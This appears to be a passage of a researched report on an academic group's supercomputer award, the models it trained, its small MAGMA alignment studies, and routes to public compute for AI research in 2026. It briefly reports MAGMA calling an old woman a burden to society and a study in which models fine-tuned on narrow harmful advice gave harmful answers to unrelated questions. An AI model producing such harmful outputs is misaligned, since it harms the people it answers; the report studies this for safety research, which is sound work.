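The large allocation made a difference for this work. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, the five large runs took about $1.0\times10^{23}$ FLOP, nearly twice as much as the two RedPajama models together. All seven runs add up to about a fifth of what the Summit award could supply at 30% of peak speed.

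### Images, Hindi, forecasts and compressed models

*CHIRP* (Roger, Humane and colleagues, 2025) describes Robin, a set of 20 models that answer questions about images. The team built them by joining each of five sizes of Pythia, EleutherAI's family of language models, to each of four sizes of an existing image encoder. Because both parts were already trained, training each combined model took only about 14 hours on a node with four AMD accelerators. Standard benchmarks barely captured the differences between the models, so the team wrote 104 open-ended questions and asked people to compare pairs of answers. People preferred the answer from the larger language model 68.5% of the time. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that the team tried as a substitute judge, chose the larger model's answer 79.4% of the time, but its individual choices matched the human ones only slightly more often than chance.

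Hi-NOLIN came from Nolano.ai, the company Rish co-founded, and the lab describes it as the first Hindi-English large language model. Lag-Llama forecasts time series, or measurements taken over time, and the lab calls it the first open-source foundation model for that purpose. In the abstract of an April 2024 talk, published by the University of Chicago (2024), Rish lists Hi-NOLIN, Robin and time-series models among the models the group produced with its time on Summit and Frontier. Neither the abstract nor the lab's project list gives test results for Hi-NOLIN or Lag-Llama.

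The 2023 award also supplied part of the computing time for the Spectra models. In *Spectra*, Kaushal, Vaidhya and colleagues (2024) credit INCITE, a 2024 allocation called SummitPlus and a "Frontier DD allocation". Oak Ridge uses "DD" for time that the centre's director distributes, so at least some of the group's Frontier time probably came from the director.

Spectra comprises 54 language models in nine sizes, from 99 million to 3.9 billion parameters. At each size, the team used 300 billion tokens of the SlimPajama dataset to train an ordinary 16-bit model and a ternary one, in which nearly every parameter is −1, 0 or +1. It then compressed the ordinary model to four lower levels of precision. The largest ternary model matched its ordinary counterpart on most tests while using about a sixth of the memory, but did worse at predicting web text.

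Kaushal and colleagues fitted a scaling law to each type:

$$L_{\text{ternary}} = \frac{185}{N^{0.26}} + 1.76, \qquad L_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{159}{N^{0.26}} + 1.67$$

The first terms of the fitted curves shrink towards zero as the number of parameters $N$ grows, but a difference of 0.09, or about 5%, remains between the two losses at any size. The curves therefore do not support the paper's conclusion that the losses converge. The practical reason to use ternary models is that they save memory.

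Spectra has some bearing on safety. The largest ternary model reproduced social stereotypes about as much as the ordinary model with the same number of parameters, and considerably more than an ordinary model that takes up similar memory. The team also suggested that ternary models might be easier to interpret, because every connection is absent, positive or negative, with equal strength, but left this for future research to test.

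### How much of this was alignment research?

The lab lists two papers under alignment. Both concern MAGMA, the model that called an old woman a burden to society.

The earlier paper, *Aligning MAGMA by Few-Shot Learning and Finetuning* (Layoun, Roger and Rish, 2022), began as a class project in Rish's course on scaling laws in the winter of 2022, before she had applied for the Summit award. Layoun, Roger and Rish put together 40 pairs of images and questions, with an ideal answer for each. They used 30 pairs for training and 10 for testing, and judged by hand whether MAGMA's answers fitted common-sense morality.

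On the 30 training pairs, 56% of MAGMA's answers were acceptable at first. Showing it one worked example before each question raised this to 67%, but with two examples it fell back to 56%, apparently because the model handled the longer prompt poorly. Fine-tuning on the 30 pairs also gave 67%. On the 10 test pairs, fine-tuning raised the score from 50% to 60%, a difference of one answer. An automatic classifier, which could not see the images, rated at least 90% of the training answers as moral. The researchers concluded that its ratings reflected whether an answer made sense.

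In the second study, *Towards Ethical Multimodal Systems*, Roger, Aïmeur and Rish (2023) tried to replace the researchers' own judgement with that of a larger group. They combined 218 images with 14 general questions, such as whether a scene was acceptable for a child, and kept 2,844 of MAGMA's answers. Student volunteers used a bot on Discord, a messaging service, to rate the answers as ethical, unethical or unclear. Each session had five fixed items at the start and five at the end, to catch people who were careless or trying to spoil the data.

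The first 50 sessions covered 1,108 answers. The team set aside those that most raters found unclear and recruited more volunteers to rate the remaining 789. By the 65th volunteer, 369 answers counted as ethical, 386 as unethical and 34 as unclear. Of the 789, 322 (41%) still had only one rating, so their "majority view" came from a single student.

The team then tested whether software could predict the ratings. A text-only classifier agreed with the volunteers 52% of the time, and a small neural network that also used the image reached 55%. Labelling every answer "unethical" would have been right 49% of the time. The researchers called the result preliminary and said the classifiers needed more work.

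Neither study needed a supercomputer. Layoun and colleagues thanked "Canada Compute" for processing power and used small batches because their GPU capacity was limited. The second paper credits Oak Ridge, alongside computers at the university, Mila and Compute Canada, but its largest task was to generate about 3,000 short answers with a model of some 6 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, and a generous 500 tokens per answer, that takes about $2\times10^{16}$ FLOP. A single V100 at 30% of its peak speed would finish in under ten minutes. Generating text is much less efficient, but even at a hundredth of that speed the job would take less than a day.

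Alignment research in the narrow sense therefore used far less than a millionth of the computing that went into the large language models. More importantly, neither paper addressed whether larger models need fewer corrections, the question for which Rish wanted a family of models, because each tested only one model at one size. The continual-pretraining study did not address it either, because its models had not been trained on human preferences. It also cannot show whether a model's safety training would survive an update with new data, which any developer using the method on a finished chatbot would need to know.

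The released models may be more useful to safety research than these two papers. Outsiders can search RedPajama-INCITE's training data to see whether a model is repeating something from it. The Spectra team released more than 500 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, and the continual-pretraining team also published checkpoints for most of its models. Researchers can use these to look for the point in training at which a behaviour appears. However, the uses cited in the project's own papers are mostly by companies and institutes building more capable language models.

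## What the route offers academics in 2026

Oak Ridge shut Summit down in November 2024, so nobody can repeat Rish's project on the same machine. The INCITE programme continues, and for 2026 it awarded time on Frontier, Summit's successor at Oak Ridge, and on Aurora and the smaller Polaris at Argonne. Applicants for 2027 could request only Frontier and Aurora.

### Who won time for 2026

INCITE (2025) chose 75 projects from 143 proposals, which together requested more than 141 million node-hours. The awards listed in the winners' fact sheets total about 69 million, roughly half the amount requested. Nineteen of the 75 projects are renewals. The other 56 came from at most 143 new proposals, so at least 39% of new proposals succeeded, which is better than the 35% of the 2022 round. The odds for a newcomer are probably lower, because INCITE sometimes labels a project as new when it follows an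 earlier award to the same team.

The programme remains open to researchers worldwide, and their topic need not serve the Department of Energy's mission. Scientists based outside the United States lead six of the 75 projects, from London, Paris, Melbourne, Canberra, Tarragona and Rehovot. None of the leaders is in Canada. INCITE also commits 10% of its time to an early-career track, which produced 14 of the awards. Applicants for 2027 qualified if they had earned their doctorate on or after 31 December 2016 and had never led an INCITE project, according to OLCF's *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027 to advance science and engineering* (2026). (OLCF is the computing centre at Oak Ridge.)

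INCITE classes only two of the 75 projects as computer science, the category in which Rish won. One is JPMorgan Chase's study of a quantum algorithm and the other is AuroraGPT, a language model for scientists. At least nine projects, most of them classed under other sciences, plan to build or adapt a foundation model:

| What the model is for | Leader's institution | Node-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Science in general (AuroraGPT) | Argonne National Laboratory | 3,000,000 Aurora, 75,000 Polaris |
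| Drugs that target RNA | Sorbonne University | 1,300,000 Aurora |
| New materials | University of Michigan | 1,000,000 Aurora |
| Patients' health records | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | 700,000 Frontier, 100,000 Aurora |
| Networks of genes and proteins | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 750,000 Frontier |
| Turbulent flow | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 650,000 Frontier |
| Protein design from written prompts | University of Chicago | 550,000 Aurora, 90,000 Polaris |
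| Images of plants | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 520,000 Frontier |
| Genomes | Argonne National Laboratory | 400,000 Aurora |

None of the 75 is for alignment or safety research. National laboratory staff lead six of the nine, and both American university projects have a co-investigator at Argonne. A university group without a partner inside the laboratories can still win time for related work. An all-Harvard team, for example, received hours on all three machines to simulate batteries and catalysts, partly to produce data for foundation-level models of the forces between atoms.

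### AuroraGPT

Rick Stevens, of Argonne and the University of Chicago, leads AuroraGPT with Ian Foster of Argonne. Their award on Aurora is the largest any 2026 project received on a single machine, and about a tenth of all the Aurora time INCITE gave out. They want to develop methods scientists can use to build their own models, from collecting the data to fine-tuning a chatbot, and to find out how training choices affect scientific reasoning. They plan to train models of 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters on general text, computer code and scientific data.

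A training curve in ALCF's *AuroraGPT* (ALCF is the Argonne computing centre) belongs to a model called AuroraGPT-7B-2T. Going by the name, it has 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes

$$6 \times (7\times10^{9}) \times (2\times10^{12}) = 8.4\times10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Training the 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens took about twice the compute of the larger RedPajama-INCITE model, which had the same number of parameters but was trained on half as many tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters would need $4.8\times10^{24}$ FLOP for the same number of tokens, six times what the whole Summit award could supply at 30% of peak speed. ALCF gives no test scores for the 7-billion-parameter model.

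AuroraGPT shows that a public machine can train a general language model from scratch. It is weaker evidence that outsiders can use one this way, because the project's leaders work at the laboratory that houses Aurora and the project serves the department's own plans for AI in science. Its summary uses "aligned" to describe instruction tuning and reinforcement learning for a chat interface, and proposes no study of whether those methods work as intended.

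The gene-network team at Oak Ridge is fine-tuning Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter open-weight model from Meta, instead of training its own model, which would take more compute.

### How far behind the frontier

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI had used about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP to train its Grok 4 model. The Summit award, at the assumed 30% of peak speed, supplied about $8\times10^{23}$, so the ratio is

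$$\frac{5\times10^{26}}{8\times10^{23}} \approx 600.$$

Current awards are somewhat larger. INCITE expected to grant 500,000 to 2 million node-hours per machine for 2027. Each Frontier node has four AMD MI250X accelerators, with a peak of 383 trillion low-precision operations a second apiece. Keeping the 30% assumption gives these totals:

| Source of compute | FLOP at 30% of peak | Share of the Grok 4 estimate |
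|---|---|---|
| Rish's Summit award | 8.0 × 10²³ | 1/600 |
| 500,000 Frontier node-hours | 8.3 × 10²³ | 1/600 |
| 2 million Frontier node-hours | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1/150 |
| All of Frontier for a year | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | about 1/4 |

Even with exclusive use of the Department of Energy's Frontier supercomputer, a team would need almost four years to match one company's training run from 2025. Newer commercial models have probably taken more computing power. Academics therefore cannot use INCITE to train models at the companies' scale, and the case for the programme depends on what they can learn from models that take hundreds of times less computing power to train.

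Rish has also worked on getting more from less compute. In her 2025 Foresight Institute talk, she covered the early GPT scaling laws and Chinchilla, a DeepMind study that worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. She also discussed models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra computation when answering, and asked why researchers might need to replace transformers with systems that work more like the brain. She had recently released a set of open-source compressed models. This work is compatible with her argument for public supercomputers, because the Spectra team needed the INCITE allocation to train its small ternary models, and a scaling law for an efficient method still requires a series of training runs.

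### Which alignment questions need pretraining

Some safety questions are about what a model learns from its original training data, and researchers can answer them only by changing the data and training again. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested whether removing text about biological threats before training makes an open-weight model safer. The team, which included Stella Biderman and Quentin Anthony, who had worked with Rish on the Summit project, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filtering. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, and did no worse than the unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

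Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens, so a run took roughly $2.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP. An allocation the size of Rish's could cover about 35 such runs. A supercomputer award lets academics train the models themselves, which access to a finished model cannot replace. The experiment is informative even without a frontier-sized model. It is also directly relevant to the objection to open models, since it tests a safeguard that is harder to remove by further training.

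Many other questions concern how a trained model behaves or what happens inside it. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned existing open-weight models on harmful advice about a narrow subject, such as medicine. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters, which a student can fine-tune on a single GPU.

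Researchers could begin to study Rish's question of whether larger models need fewer corrections by using models that are already available. Companies now release families of open-weight models in many sizes, and a researcher could apply the same human feedback to each. But developers may change the training data from one size to the next, or train the small models on the large ones' answers, so a difference between sizes might come from the training method rather than scale. A preliminary study would still be cheap, and would show whether it is worth applying for supercomputer time to train a controlled series.

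### What makes the route hard

New proposals for 2027 were due by 15 June 2026, with awards expected in November and computing time from January. A team that missed the deadline must wait until January 2028 unless it finds computing time elsewhere. The research can change considerably in that time, but an award gives a team some freedom to adapt its project. Rish's team applied in June 2022 and used part of its computing time to reproduce LLaMA, which Meta announced eight months after that application. Under OLCF's *PI Agreement* (2024), project leaders must report a change of scope so that the laboratory can reassess export controls.

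Academics can also get computing time outside the calendar. The directors of both centres accept requests for small allocations all year. The ALCC programme, whose awards start in July, gets 10% to 30% of the time on each of its machines, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025).

Most AI researchers write their software for Nvidia GPUs, while Frontier uses AMD chips and Aurora uses Intel ones. In its *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*, INCITE asks for timings from the program the team will run, including time spent reading and writing data. Teams can supply figures from other machines, even Summit, if they explain how the figures convert, but timings from the requested machine are stronger evidence. A student may therefore spend months porting code and measuring its performance before training anything. insideHPC's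 *OLCF Issues Call for Mod/Sim Proposals for Next-Gen ‘Discovery’ Supercomputer* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge expects its next machine, Discovery, in 2028, so someone who starts a doctorate now may have to port the code twice.

INCITE also expects most projects to use at least 20% of a machine in their main runs. On Frontier that is about 1,900 nodes, or 7,500 accelerators. The RedPajama team's largest job used only 11% of Summit, and a bigger job would have harmed the model's training. INCITE allows AI projects a different pattern of use, and it accepts large sets of separate runs as long as the total work would take too long on a smaller system. It rejects small jobs bundled together only to reach the threshold. Under this rule, a series of models for a scaling law has a good claim, unlike fine-tuning a few released models.

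The centre's consultant helps keep such runs going, but the team also needs its own engineers. Applicants must name the people already in place, say whom they will hire and explain how they would replace anyone who leaves. They are ineligible unless the money for all this is committed when they apply. Many AI groups with good ideas will fail at this step, before reviewers compare their proposals with those on fusion reactors and black holes.

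The competition is hard to judge in advance because INCITE ranks proposals from very different fields by their potential impact. Most 2026 winners simulate physical systems, and several of the AI projects aim for a concrete benefit, such as identifying veterans at high risk of suicide. An alignment proposal would have to make an equally clear case, with milestones and computing hours for each experiment. INCITE does not publish the proposals it rejects, so the absence of alignment awards may reflect a lack of applications rather than reviewers' dislike of the subject.

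#### Access and release

Nationality can still exclude a member of an otherwise eligible team. Oak Ridge's 2024 agreement denies access to applicants from Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, and OLCF's computing policy adds Sudan. At Argonne, project leaders must approve and renew their members' accounts, including clearances for foreign nationals, under rules ALCF (2026) issued in May. The Department of Energy's *DOE O 142.3C* (2026), an order on foreign nationals' access, exempts some requests for non-sensitive information that is public or due for publication, but this exemption may not cover a foreign student's account on the machine.

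Teams that get free computer time are expected to publish their results. Rish's group also released its model weights, which is a precedent for other teams to do so. The restrictions on data may matter more for safety research. Oak Ridge bans malicious software and national security information, which it says includes the design or development of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. A study like *Deep Ignorance*, which tries to restore a model's knowledge of biological threats, could come close to breaking these rules, as could a test of whether a model writes working computer viruses. A team planning either should get the centre's written view before applying.

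### Other sources of compute

INCITE describes its awards as often 100 times larger than those of more widely available programmes, which makes them too large for most alignment projects. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in 2024. NAIRR gives US-based researchers and teachers time on public machines and companies' cloud services, and it suits fine-tuning and evaluation better than pretraining. The NSF's ACCESS network shares university supercomputers. Since October 2025 it has barred users associated with organisations on several US government lists (ACCESS, 2025). One is the export-control Entity List, which includes some Chinese universities.

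A different approach is to pay one group to train open models for everybody. In August 2025 the NSF committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the maker of OLMo. Ai2 publishes its models with their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Researchers who want to study how a behaviour develops during training can use these checkpoints, which removes much of the need for their own supercomputer allocation. The project does not help researchers who need to change the training data, because Ai2 chooses what to train.

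The nearest option for a student at Mila is TamIA, an AI research cluster at Université Laval that Mila runs with Calcul Québec, the province's academic computing organisation. It has Nvidia GPUs, so most code runs without porting, but it is far smaller than Frontier.

In March 2023 LAION, one of Rish's partners on Summit, petitioned governments for a much bigger international public facility, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, with at least 100,000 accelerators for open-source AI and safety research. No such facility followed. The closest European plan was the European Commission's February 2025 proposal for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, but these were meant for industry as well as science. Jülich, another of the Summit partners, opened the public supercomputer JUPITER in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

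The Department of Energy's new funding goes mainly to AI for science. Its Genesis Mission had 297 projects in its first year, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Graham (2026) reports in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* that the October announcement included $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship. Researchers can use such grants to pay people, which they can't do with an INCITE award.

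### Advice for a doctoral student

A doctoral student cannot use INCITE's early-career track, which requires a finished doctorate, and would struggle to assemble the staff and money for an ordinary application. The student's realistic option is to join a group that already has computing time or a partner at one of the centres. A supervisor who earned a doctorate within the past ten years and has never led an INCITE project could apply through the early-career track, though Rish does not qualify.

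Most students should begin with open-weight models and ask for a large allocation only when an experiment requires different pretraining. This produces early results that the group can use as evidence in a proposal. It also makes the thesis less dependent on a one-year award, which may never arrive or may end well before the student finishes.

A prospective supervisor should be able to answer these questions:

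- Which machine does the group have time on now, when does that time end, and how many hours could a new student use?
- Has anyone in the group trained a model on AMD or Intel chips, and will that person still be there next year?
- Who pays the engineers if the next grant application fails?
- What would the thesis contain if the group never received another large allocation?
- Who decides whether the student may publish the weights, the checkpoints and the training data?
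- Could the student's nationality, or a collaborator's employer, delay or prevent an account?

The second question is also worth asking the group's current students, since they are usually the ones who restart the job when it crashes.
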